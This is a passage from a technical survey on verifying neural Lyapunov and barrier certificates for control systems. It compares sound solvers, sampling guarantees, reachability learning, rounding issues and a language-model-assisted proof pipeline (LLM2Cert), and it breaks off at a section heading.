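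The 58-hour result for the quadrotor, a drone moving in a vertical plane, establishes less than the others. Li and colleagues set c₁ to 0.2 and c₂ to 0.20001, which reduces the band to little more than the surface V = 0.2. The proof shows that a drone starting inside the surface stays inside, but not that it settles at its target.

For the full Lyapunov condition on the quadrotor and two other six-variable aircraft models, they relied on an empirical check. A program followed the gradient from many starting points towards states that violate the condition, and found none. Even this check failed for a twelve-variable quadrotor in three dimensions, because longer searches often found new counterexamples. For that model, they simulated more than a million trajectories from the estimated safe region, and all converged. If the starting states were independent draws, the holdout formula gives a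 bound of ε ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻⁹ on the share of starts from which a simulated trajectory fails to converge.

A controller can pass a simulation test without having a valid certificate. When Li and colleagues left out the second stage of training, which removes counterexamples, the cart-pole and planar quadrotor controllers still passed the trajectory test in every run, but none of the Lyapunov functions passed the gradient search. The trajectories converged, but V did not decrease everywhere along them, as the theorem requires.

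They attribute the loss of precision in higher dimensions to the product ∇V·f, which contains one multiplication per state variable, each with its own relaxation error. The discrete-time condition does not contain this product, and the earlier bound-propagation work they compare against uses discrete time.

### What drives the cost

Four of the published benchmarks can be used to compare networks of different sizes on the same system with the same solver. Peruffo and colleagues tested dReal on these four systems in 2020, and Vertovec and colleagues reused them as their first four, with small changes to some of the sets. The 2020 barriers were small networks, such as a single layer of ten neurons, mostly with polynomial activations.

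| System | n | dReal, small network of 2020 | dReal, tanh network of Vertovec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 0.002 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 0.01 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 | 3 | 0.005 s | timed out |
| Darboux | 2 | 0.024 s | timed out |

Network size explains only part of the difference. The newer test also imposes the rate condition throughout the safe set, while the older one imposed it only on the boundary, and the two tests ran on different computers. Even so, the running times differ by a factor of more than 100,000 at the same state dimension, so dimension alone is a poor predictor of how long dReal will take.

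Peruffo and colleagues also checked systems with four, six and eight variables, and Z3 took an average of 0.7, 0.7 and 32 seconds per call, respectively. Eight dimensions were manageable because the rest of the problem was very simple. The dynamics were linear, and the barriers had two neurons with linear activations, so B was just a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant.

The number of neurons is only a rough guide to how hard a property is to prove. A ReLU whose input keeps one sign over the whole cell is linear there and adds no error to the bounds. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition rewrites a network so that its outputs are unchanged but more ReLU inputs change sign within the cell, which makes the same property harder to prove.

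The effect of nonlinear dynamics on solving time is harder to isolate, because the networks and certified regions also differed between systems. dReal took 359 seconds on the linear double integrator and nearly 11 hours on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has a cubic term. Path tracking took the least time of all, although its equations contain a sine, a cosine and a division.

Every method that splits a region into cells needs more of them when the condition holds by a smaller margin. The error of a linear bound shrinks roughly with the square of the cell's width. If a condition holds with a margin m, the cells must therefore be about √m wide, and covering an n-dimensional region takes about m^(−n/2) of them, up to constants. Cutting the margin to a hundredth multiplies the number of cells by 100 in two dimensions, by 10,000 in four and by a million in six. Interval arithmetic would square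 these factors, because its error shrinks only in proportion to the width. Adaptive splitting needs fewer cells than this worst case, since Vertovec and colleagues found that the mesh stayed coarse except where B or its condition was close to zero.

Verification of a four-variable cart-pole took 36 minutes in one study and 21 hours in another, and differences in the margins and in the property being proved may also explain this gap. The barrier function in the first study only had to show that some input keeps the cart on its track. In the second, the Lyapunov function had to decrease nearly all the way to the balance point under one particular neural controller.

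### Larger networks at the same dimension

Verification on the Darboux system has become faster and has extended to larger networks. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reported 4.3 seconds for a barrier with 96 ReLUs, on which dReal and Z3 each ran for more than three hours. The method checks the linear pieces of the network that the barrier's boundary crosses, since the gradient is constant on each piece. *SEEV* (2024) reported 3.3 seconds for a network of width 512, on which an earlier exact verifier took 631 seconds. The tanh network of Vertovec and colleagues has 66,000 parameters. All of these networks have two inputs.

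The dimension has not risen in the same way. The 2023 ReLU method has more pieces to check as the network or n grows. The largest full proofs by Vertovec and colleagues and by Li and colleagues are both for four variables.

The 2026 round of the main competition for neural network verifiers shows the same imbalance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. The benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. Those concerned with control certificates are tiny by comparison:

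| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural safety certificates (cersyve) | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Lyapunov stability of a planar quadrotor (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | about 150,000 | 138 million |

The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of inputs than on how much the function bends within the region the proof has to cover. This is why a tool that accepts 150,000 inputs can still have trouble with six. The image properties concern small changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel, and the network is close to linear over such a small region. A safety certificate has to satisfy its conditions across the entire state space, as Ladner and colleagues point out in describing the first benchmark in the table.

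The quadrotor benchmark also replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof then applies only to the network, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, so the 21-hour cart-pole proof would have exceeded the limit.

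A second 2026 competition tests tools that don't use certificates. They compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach, and move it forward in time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes four such tools and twelve benchmarks, the same twelve as in 2025. In one benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight starts in a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.1 and must keep every variable between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The starting box fills about 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted region. These tools save work by covering only the states reachable from a small set within a limited time, so their conclusions apply only to that starting set and period.

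### Keeping soundness in higher dimensions

Engineers can sometimes get a sound proof without covering a high-dimensional space at all, but each method works only for certain systems or certificates.

**Decomposition** splits the system into subsystems with a small certificate for each. Suppose every subsystem i has a function Vᵢ that is positive away from the equilibrium and satisfies

V̇ᵢ ≤ −aᵢVᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼVⱼ,

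where aᵢ measures how fast the subsystem settles by itself, and gᵢⱼ ≥ 0 how strongly subsystem j disturbs it. If there are positive weights wᵢ such that Σᵢ wᵢgᵢⱼ < aⱼwⱼ for every j, then the weighted sum of the Vᵢ decreases and is a Lyapunov function for the whole system. Finding the weights is a linear programme. The expensive part is proving the local inequalities, each of which involves only one subsystem and those that affect it. With ten intervals per axis, a grid for twelve variables has 10¹² cells. If the system consists of six pairs of variables in a chain, no local inequality involves more than six variables, and six grids of that size have 6 million cells between them.

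The subsystems must disturb each other weakly enough. Take ẋ₁ = −x₁ + kx₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂ − kx₁, with Vᵢ = xᵢ². Since 2|x₁x₂| ≤ x₁² + x₂², each Vᵢ satisfies the inequality with a = 2 − |k| and g = |k|, and the weights exist only if |k| < 1. But the system is stable for every k, because the two disturbances cancel in V̇₁ + V̇₂. The local inequalities bound only the sizes of the disturbances, so this cancellation is lost. The data-driven method for infinite networks, described earlier, combines subsystem functions on the same principle.

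**Sparsity** can make sum-of-squares programmes smaller. Suppose twelve variables form a chain in which each affects only its neighbours, and the certificate has the form V₁(x₁) + … + V₁₂(x₁₂). Its rate of change is then a sum of terms that each contain three consecutive variables, so the programme can replace one matrix with ten smaller ones, one for each group of three. At k = 3, each smaller matrix is 20 × 20, compared with 455 × 455 for the single matrix, and the number of unknown entries falls from 103,740 to 2,100. This requires the certificate to have the separable form and the proof to split along the same groups. A system may have a certificate but none that meets both conditions.

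**Architectures built for verification** restrict the network instead. The order-preserving networks discussed earlier reduce a condition on a whole region to checks at selected points, provided the dynamics also preserve order. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark of two-level lattice networks, which compute minima and maxima of linear functions and have fast specialised verifiers. These networks have up to 67 million parameters when written in the standard layered form, but only two inputs. Peruffo and colleagues alternated linear and polynomial layers so that even a deep network would expand to a low-degree polynomial, which an SMT solver can handle.

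All these restrictions limit the flexibility that is the reason for using neural networks. Vertovec and colleagues chose tanh because it consistently gave the largest certified safe sets, and they used a large network on Darboux to certify a larger set than earlier work had. A barrier that is easier to verify may certify a smaller region of states, and the controller then has to keep the machine inside that region.

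## Experiments with sampling guarantees, alone and against proof tools

The full proofs in the previous section covered systems with at most four state variables. Researchers have used random sampling to obtain guarantees for systems with nine, ten and 500 variables, often within minutes. How these results compare with proofs depends on what each guarantee covers and how hard the test systems were.

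### Both methods on the same systems

Kong and colleagues ran a sound method and a sampling method on the same systems. The systems are under constant random disturbance, so the certificate bounds the probability of reaching a goal set without entering an unsafe set first. It is a neural network V with a number λ such that

- V ≥ 0 throughout the region,
- V ≤ 1 on the starting set,
- V ≥ λ on the unsafe set,
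- V falls on average at every state outside the goal and unsafe sets.

The average rate of change in the last condition is ∇V·f plus a term that combines the second derivatives of V with the noise strength. Since V starts at 1 or below, never goes negative and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ. The system therefore reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, and a target of 0.95 requires λ = 20.

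In the sound method, the proof is part of the training. The program divides the region into cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound V and its average rate of change on each cell. The training loss adds up the amounts by which these bounds miss the conditions. For example, if the lower bound on V is 17 on an unsafe cell, that cell adds 3 to the loss. The bounds depend smoothly on the network's weights, so gradient descent can reduce the loss. During training, the program also splits the worst cells and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a comfortable margin. Once the loss reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate and needs no further check.

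After ordinary training, the sampling method freezes every layer except the last and solves the linear programme described earlier. The solution gives the last-layer weights with the largest λ that satisfy the conditions at N sampled states. This step was essential because, with the weights from ordinary training, every network violated a condition at one or more of the samples.

One test system is an inverted pendulum under a neural controller. The others are geometric Brownian motions, in which the noise is proportional to the state. Each variable lies between −100 and 100. The system starts in a small box away from the centre and must reach a cube around the origin. The sampling results in the table use N = 10⁵ and β = 10⁻⁹.

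| System | n | Sound training | Cells | Sampling | ε | Neurons in last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 423 s | 9,227 | 2.7 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 13.9 s | 607 | 9.5 s | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 64 |
| Brownian motion | 3 | 640 s | 7,319 | 9.4 s | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 64 |
| Brownian motion | 4 | 4,241 s | 61,228 | 2.8 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| Brownian motion | 5 | 114,282 s | 342,208 | 2.8 s | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
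| Brownian motion | 10 | not run | – | 9.5 s | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 64 |

Sound training took about 8,200 times as long with five variables as with two, a roughly twentyfold increase per added variable. At that rate, ten variables would take more than 10,000 years. The networks for four and five variables were smaller than those for two and three, and without that difference the growth would probably have been steeper. The sound method still handled more variables than an earlier tool by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, which trains first and verifies afterwards. That tool ran out of memory on three variables after creating 434,186 cells.

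The sampling columns depend on the width of the last hidden layer, which Kong and colleagues list in their appendix, and not on n. With 16 neurons, the linear programme has 18 decision variables: 16 weights, a bias and λ. With 64 neurons, it has 66. Putting d = 18 and d = 66 into the exact binomial sum of the scenario theorem gives ε = 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.3 × 10⁻³, the two values in the table. The simpler formula they quote in their theorem would give 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻³. With a million samples, ε was ten times smaller and the running time about ten times longer, so the ten-variable system took 94 seconds.

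The times are only roughly comparable. Sound training ran on a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, while sampling ran on a single thread of another machine with 32 GB. The sampling times grow in proportion to N, so they probably don't include the ordinary training that comes first. Neither difference could explain the 40,000-fold gap at five variables.

### What the two guarantees cover

Sound training proved that each system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 0.95, the target set by Kong and colleagues. The sampling runs on Brownian motion gave probabilities of 0.999 and above, because the linear programme makes λ as large as the samples allow. These higher figures depend on the conditions also holding in the part of the region that ε leaves unverified.

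That part can be larger than ε because they did not sample uniformly. In ten dimensions, the starting box fills only 10⁻¹³ of the region, so uniform draws would almost certainly have missed it. They took a tenth of the samples from each of the starting, goal and unsafe sets, and the other seven tenths from the rest of the region. A sample then lands in a violation that fills a fraction q of the starting box with probability of about q/10. With ε = 1.3 × 10⁻³, the starting condition could fail on 1.3 per cent of the box. In the rest of the region, the conditions could fail on about 0.19 per cent of the volume. In ten dimensions, a cube of that volume is more than half as wide as the whole region.

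Another reason to be careful with the high probabilities is how λ changed with the sample size. For ten variables, the reported probability rose from 0.99994 with 10⁵ samples to 0.999994 with 10⁶, so λ grew tenfold. But extra samples add constraints, so they cannot raise the best λ for a given set of frozen layers. Something else, perhaps the frozen layers, probably changed between the two runs.

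The Brownian family is also an easy test. Apart from the noise, its dynamics are linear and pull every state towards the origin. For |x|², the sum of the squared variables, these dynamics contribute −3|x|² to the average rate of change and the noise adds 0.04|x|². The total is −2.96|x|² for any number of variables, so |x|² satisfies the hardest condition in every dimension.

Raising it to a power turns it into a strong certificate. In the ten-variable task, |x|² is at most 30,825 on the starting box and at least 57,600 on the unsafe box. The function

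V(x) = (|x|²/30,825)³⁷

still falls on average everywhere except at the origin. It is at most 1 on the starting box and more than 10¹⁰ on the unsafe box, so the system reaches its goal before entering that box with probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. This is a sound result in ten dimensions, without samples or cells. (The full task also forbids leaving the region, which this function does not rule out.) The long running times of sound training on this family therefore come largely from the use of neural networks and cells, and they are weak evidence that ten-dimensional systems are beyond proof.

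Kong and colleagues also applied sound training to a much less convenient system, a model of NASA's XV-15, whose tilting rotors let it hover like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. The model has three state variables: airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt. The controller must take the aircraft from near-hover to forward flight despite complicated aerodynamics and random disturbances. Training the controller and the certificate together took 82,071 seconds (almost 23 hours) and needed 167,411 cells. It produced a proof that the transition succeeds with probability at least 0.95, and every simulated flight succeeded.

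The three-variable Brownian system had taken 640 seconds, less than a hundredth of the time, but its controller was given in advance. Kong and colleagues report no sampling run on the aircraft, so the pendulum is the only system with nonlinear dynamics on which they compare the two methods.

### Learned reachable sets checked by simulation

Kong and colleagues sample states, so their ε does not limit how many runs fail. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) had already measured failing runs on systems with up to nine variables.

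They start from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which assigns each state the greatest clearance from the unsafe set that any control can maintain until a fixed final time. A state is safe if this value is positive. The standard method computes the values by solving a partial differential equation on a grid. Lin and Bansal used a grid with 101 points per axis to check a three-variable example. At that resolution, a grid has about a million points in three dimensions and about 10¹⁸ in nine.

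DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation at random states and times. The network also supplies a controller that steers towards higher values. But training does not bound the network's error, so some states with positive learned values may be unsafe.

Lin and Bansal correct for this by replacing zero with a threshold that they find by simulation.

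1. Draw N states at random from those whose learned value is above the current threshold, and simulate the controller from each one.
2. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failing starts, and draw a new batch.
3. Stop when an entire batch succeeds.

They chose ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683 for a problem whose only decision variable is the threshold. The procedure usually stopped after three or four rounds. It does not use the last batch to set the threshold, so that batch amounts to a holdout check on the final set.

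| System | n | Safe set lost in the correction | Failure rate in a million new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 0% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Car reaching a target | 3 | 10% | not reported |
| Rocket landing | 6 | not reported | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 26% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

They also stopped training one network for the obstacle problem after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 passes, to see whether the check would catch a poor solution. The learned set included unsafe states, and the correction removed nearly all of them, leaving a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

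Lin and Bansal took the larger loss with nine variables as a sign that the learned values are less accurate in higher dimensions. The failure rates are far below the guaranteed 10⁻³, and the validation runs would have supported a better guarantee. For the three cars, the holdout formula gives ε = 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the same β, based on five failures in a million runs.

A single failure with a high learned value can raise the threshold enough to exclude a large volume of safe states. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures and accept a larger ε. In the three-car problem, loosening ε from 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

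They also retrained the network on the clearances that its own controller achieved in simulation. With ε fixed at 10⁻⁴, this raised the certified volume from 0.782 to 0.800 for the cars and from 0.334 to 0.366 for the rocket. Retraining made the most difference when they added no-go zones to the rocket problem, where the original network yielded no certifiable set at that ε and the retrained one yielded a volume of 0.19.

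Like other guarantees based on whole runs, these apply only to starting states drawn in the same way and to the simulated time span. They also don't cover worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal left to future work. The starting states that fail could be close together, as in the earlier hidden cube example.

### Conformal prediction as a scenario method

Lin and Bansal derived their second guarantee separately from scenario theory and from conformal prediction, and obtained the same formula. Machine-learning researchers use conformal prediction to attach an error rate to the output of any model. The user scores each of N calibration samples, with higher scores for worse results, then removes the k highest scores and takes the highest remaining one as a threshold. If no two scores are equal, a new score is equally likely to fall into any of the N + 1 gaps that the old ones create. The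 threshold has k + 1 of these gaps above it, so the new score exceeds it with probability (k + 1)/(N + 1).

The same threshold solves a scenario programme with one decision variable, which finds the smallest number that is no lower than any sampled score left after k samples are discarded. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) derived the scenario bound on the average violation from conformal prediction, and the conformal guarantee from scenario theory.

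The figure (k + 1)/(N + 1) is an average over all possible calibration sets. For 1,000 samples and k = 0, it is about 0.1 per cent. A particular calibration set may be misleading, and to keep the chance of this to β = 10⁻⁹, the holdout formula with k failures raises the bound to 2.05 per cent. In one of Lin and Bansal's tests, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs failed, which gives ε = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ at β = 0.1.

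Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, found a mistake in the conformal version of the argument. Conformal prediction requires the user to fix k before seeing the calibration samples, but Lin and Bansal set it to the number of failures they observed. A valid correction has to cover every possible number of failures, which leaves only β/(N + 1) for each and weakens the bound. In tests on a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 samples and β = 10⁻⁹, the corrected conformal bound averaged 0.0280, compared with 0.0226 for the holdout check. With 15,000 samples, the averages were 0.0084 and 0.0073.

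The mistake does not affect Lin and Bansal's numbers for a set they fixed before drawing the samples, because the holdout formula allows any observed number of failures. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout check or scenario optimisation for such guarantees. Conformal prediction remains useful for adjusting a poor set, although a scenario programme with one variable makes an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples.

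### Later work on DeepReach

Researchers have since tried to make the learned values more accurate. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes versions that build the safety boundary into the network's formula, and others that start training from approximate solutions found by model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. High-dimensional systems with complex dynamics and constraints are still difficult for DeepReach, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026).

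In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) add a second check while the system is running. They test it in simulated drone races with twelve state variables, where a drone must safely overtake an opponent. Before the race, they simulate runs from pairs of nearby starting states under the same control inputs and record how far each pair drifts apart at each time step. The largest drifts determine a cautious certified set.

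During the race, if the drone is outside the certified set, the program places a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates runs from random states inside the ball. If any runs fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude their starting states and samples again, until every run in a batch succeeds. The learned controller flies the drone inside the certified set or the ball, and a planning controller flies it elsewhere. The combination succeeded more often than the baseline methods.

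In their guarantee for the first set, the drift limit at each time step fails with probability at most ε, but the certificate relies on the limits holding at all T + 1 steps. Unless the sample count allows for T + 1 decision variables, the chance of a wrong certificate could be as high as (T + 1)ε.

Sound methods also exist for learned reachable sets. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves how the network's error in satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation relates to the accuracy of the reachable set. An SMT solver bounds this error over the whole domain, and any counterexamples it finds are fed back into training. The guarantee holds for every state, but the solver again has to cover the state space.

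### Estimating the worst value

Lin and Bansal accept a small share of failures. In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) try to remove that share by estimating the worst value of a Lyapunov condition from samples. As in Li and colleagues' work, V̇ must be negative throughout a band between two level sets of V. A separate proof covers the inner set.

SCORE looks for high values of V̇ with many random walks that drift uphill:

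x(k+1) = x(k) + η∇V̇(x(k)) + √(2Tη) · noise.

Here η is the step size, and the temperature T controls how strongly the noise disturbs the climb. If a walk leaves the region, it returns to the nearest point in the region. The program groups the walks into blocks and keeps only the highest final value from each block.

Extreme-value theory describes the distribution of such block maxima when the blocks are large. Under Zanotta and colleagues' assumptions, this distribution has a finite upper end at μ − σ/ξ, where μ is its location, σ its scale and ξ < 0 its shape. This upper end is the true maximum of V̇. SCORE fits μ, σ and ξ, then repeats the fit on resampled data to obtain an upper confidence limit for the maximum. It accepts the certificate if this limit is below zero and the data pass a goodness-of-fit test.

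Zanotta and colleagues could compare certified areas on the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator because the exact boundary of the region from which its trajectories converge is known. Sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of the region. SCORE certified 83 per cent with the same polynomial Lyapunov function, at 99 per cent confidence, and 37 per cent with a Lyapunov function from Zanotta and colleagues' own, simpler method. The 83 per cent result is the fairer test of SCORE because both methods checked the same function.

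For the second experiment, they gave each tool ten minutes per task and increased the number of state variables.

| Method | Largest dimension accepted |
|---|---|
| Two types of neural network, each with an SMT solver | 2 |
| A shallow neural network with an SMT solver | 10 |
| Sum-of-squares programming | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

### The 500-dimensional claim

The system in this test is ẋ = Mx, where M is a matrix with no zero pattern to exploit, and all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. An exact method for such systems has existed for more than a century. Solve the matrix equation

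MᵀP + PM = −I

for P, where I is the identity matrix. The function V(x) = xᵀPx then satisfies V̇ = −|x|², so it is a Lyapunov function on the entire state space. A solution with positive eigenvalues exists exactly when the system is stable.

For example, the Lyapunov equation for the two-dimensional system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ gives V = 0.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂², and differentiating confirms that V̇ = −x₁² − x₂². The number of arithmetic steps grows with the cube of the dimension, and an ordinary computer needs seconds for 500 variables. A rigorous bound on the rounding error then turns the result into a proof.

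If a quadratic candidate V is already given, the check is even simpler, because V̇ is also quadratic and the eigenvalues of one 500 × 500 matrix determine its sign. The experiment therefore shows that SCORE can run in 500 dimensions, where general-purpose verifiers ran out of time, but not that sampling can certify a system that exact methods cannot. Zanotta and colleagues report no nonlinear test above two dimensions.

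SCORE's confidence level, nominally 99.99 per cent in this test, also depends on mixing, which means that the random walks have run long enough to reach their long-term distribution. If V̇ has a narrow positive peak that none of the walks has found, the block maxima do not reflect it, and the fitted upper end can be negative although the certificate is invalid. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that finite runs cannot generally establish adequate mixing and that passing the test of fit does not prove it, so they call the result a conditional certificate. The linear test is a weak check of the mixing assumption, since a quadratic V̇ has no narrow peaks for the walks to miss.

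Even with perfect mixing, high dimensions make the maximum hard to estimate. Zanotta and colleagues prove that the probability of a sample landing within z of the maximum shrinks like

z^(n/p) as z approaches zero,

where p describes the shape of the peak and equals 2 for an ordinary rounded one. In two dimensions, halving z halves the probability. In 500 dimensions, it divides the probability by 2²⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁵.

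For a rounded peak at temperature T in n dimensions, samples lie nT/2 below the maximum on average, which is T in two dimensions and 250T in 500. In 500 dimensions, the chance that a sample comes within 125T of the maximum is less than 10⁻²⁰. SCORE can reduce these distances by lowering the temperature, but walks with less noise take longer to escape from lower peaks, so mixing becomes harder to achieve.

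The fitted distribution has to extrapolate over the remaining distance. In theory its shape is ξ = −p/n, or −0.004 for 500 variables, which puts the upper end 250 scale units above the location μ. If the fit returned −0.05 instead, the estimated upper end would be only 20 units above μ. In two dimensions the theoretical shape is −1 and the upper end is one unit above μ, so the good result on the Van der Pol oscillator is little evidence that the extrapolation is accurate in 500 dimensions.

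## How strict a proof is, and proofs written by language models

Many published proofs establish a slightly weaker statement than the stability or safety theorem needs, even though a sound verifier is supposed to check every state. In October 2026, Cao and colleagues tested five earlier pipelines on the 51 systems that at least one of the pipelines could handle. Under the pipelines' own rules, 19 systems passed. When they rechecked those certificates against the exact conditions, only 11 systems still passed.

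For four of the lost certificates, the solver returned δ-sat. The other four came from a sum-of-squares tool and failed an exact recheck. These outcomes show only that the pipelines had not proved the certificates, which may still be correct. All four certificates from Vertovec and colleagues' bound propagator survived.

### Conditions that tools relax

dReal answers δ-sat for near misses and real counterexamples alike, so a pipeline that counts δ-sat as a pass can accept a false condition.

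This problem arises for Lyapunov functions at the origin. For ẋ = −x and V = x², the rate of change is V̇ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But with δ = 0.001, V̇ is within δ of violating the condition V̇ < 0 at every state closer to the origin than 0.022, so dReal may return δ-sat even though V is valid. A smaller δ makes this interval narrower, but some interval remains for any δ > 0.

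Many pipelines therefore leave out a ball around the origin. Its radius is often 0.01 or 0.1 in the papers from which Cao and colleagues took their systems, and for one pendulum it is 0.4, in a region of radius 4. A check that leaves out this ball can succeed even when the origin is unstable. For the system ẋ = 0.0001x − x³, V = x² decreases wherever |x| is above 0.01, so a check that skips everything within 0.02 of the origin succeeds, but trajectories that start near the origin move away from it and settle at 0.01 or −0.01. Such a check proves only that trajectories end up near the target, which is a weaker theorem but enough for many machines.

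Two of the source papers close the gap by treating the neighbourhood of the origin separately, since the dynamics there are almost linear. A quadratic V that decreases strictly for the linear part also decreases for the full system in a small enough ball, and a bound on the nonlinear remainder determines how small the ball must be.

Z3 and a similar solver, Yices, do not support sines and cosines, so some authors replace them with the first terms of their Taylor series. The proof then applies to a different system. For example, replacing sin x with x turns ẋ = −sin x into ẋ = −x, which settles at 0 from every starting state, whereas the original has another resting point at π. The replacement is sound if the proof includes a bound on the error, or if the error has a known sign. Cos x, for instance, is never less than 1 − x²/2, so a proof can use that polynomial where it needs a lower bound.

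### Rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change a result. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that verifiers that neglect floating-point error can give wrong verdicts. They searched for inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness (that small changes to an input cannot change its label). They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

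A careful verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that they enclose the exact value. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a deployed network's output can still fall outside these bounds, because the network also runs in floating-point arithmetic, perhaps with a different precision or order of operations. A sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, and a network can use it as a hidden switch that changes its behaviour after deployment. They built networks that exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound, is one possible remedy.

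Such networks are deliberately sabotaged. For a controller that nobody has tampered with, the effect of rounding depends on the margin of the certificate. In the two-variable system from the start, where B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, an error of size e in each control input changes Ḃ by at most 2(|x₁| + |x₂|)e, which is at most 2.83e on the unit circle. Since Ḃ ≤ −0.3 there, the proof tolerates input errors of up to 0.1, far more than ordinary rounding causes. A hidden switch could move the inputs across their whole range from −1 to 1, which is too much for this margin. A condition that holds by only 10⁻⁷ might not survive even ordinary rounding. Random tests have an advantage here because an engineer can run them on the deployed controller, with its actual rounding.

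### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are also large programs written for speed, and a bug in one can make it accept a false condition. Proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For example, the inequalities x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.6 have no common solution because adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2, and the checker only has to repeat the addition.

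These tools are still immature. The verifier Marabou produces proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic. *PICID* (2025) mentions only one checker that has been formally proved correct, and that checker is restricted to small networks because it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. PICID extends Marabou to write proofs in a standard format, and it significantly outperformed two earlier tools that use the same format.

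Proof size is another obstacle, because large proofs use up memory. The verifier also has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format does not support. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes work in progress on shorter proofs that use a simplified network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that shrinks proofs after they are produced and adds 7 to 20 per cent to the running time.

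None of this reduces the number of cells. A verifier that splits the state space needs a piece of proof for every final cell. Vertovec and colleagues examined three million regions for the four-variable cart-pole, so a checkable proof of their result would have at least 1.5 million pieces.

### LLM2Cert

Cao and colleagues avoid cells wherever a condition has a short algebraic proof. Their system, LLM2Cert, works as follows.

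1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, receives the equations and the sets involved. It proposes a certificate as a formula and, where necessary, a controller.
2. A program turns each premise of the theorem into a condition on that formula and tests the conditions on up to 5,000 sampled states. Any violation goes back to the model.
3. Four SMT solvers try the conditions that they can express, for up to 30 seconds each. Only an "unsat" counts as proof.
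4. For conditions that end in δ-sat or a timeout, and for some that skip the solvers, the model writes a proof in Lean. It has six rounds and 15 minutes per condition, and it cannot alter the statement to be proved.
5. If a condition remains open, the model proposes a new certificate. It can make up to five proposals within 40 minutes per system.

The benchmark has 105 tasks. LLM2Cert verified 81 of them.

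| Source of the systems | Tasks | SMT only | Lean only | Both, one proposal without feedback | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 80 | 53 | 57 | 54 | 66 |
| Extended versions | 11 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| New, 5 to 10 variables | 14 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 105 | 57 | 60 | 63 | 81 |

LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems that the earlier pipelines could handle. The earlier pipelines, by their own criteria, verified two systems that LLM2Cert did not.

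### One condition in Lean

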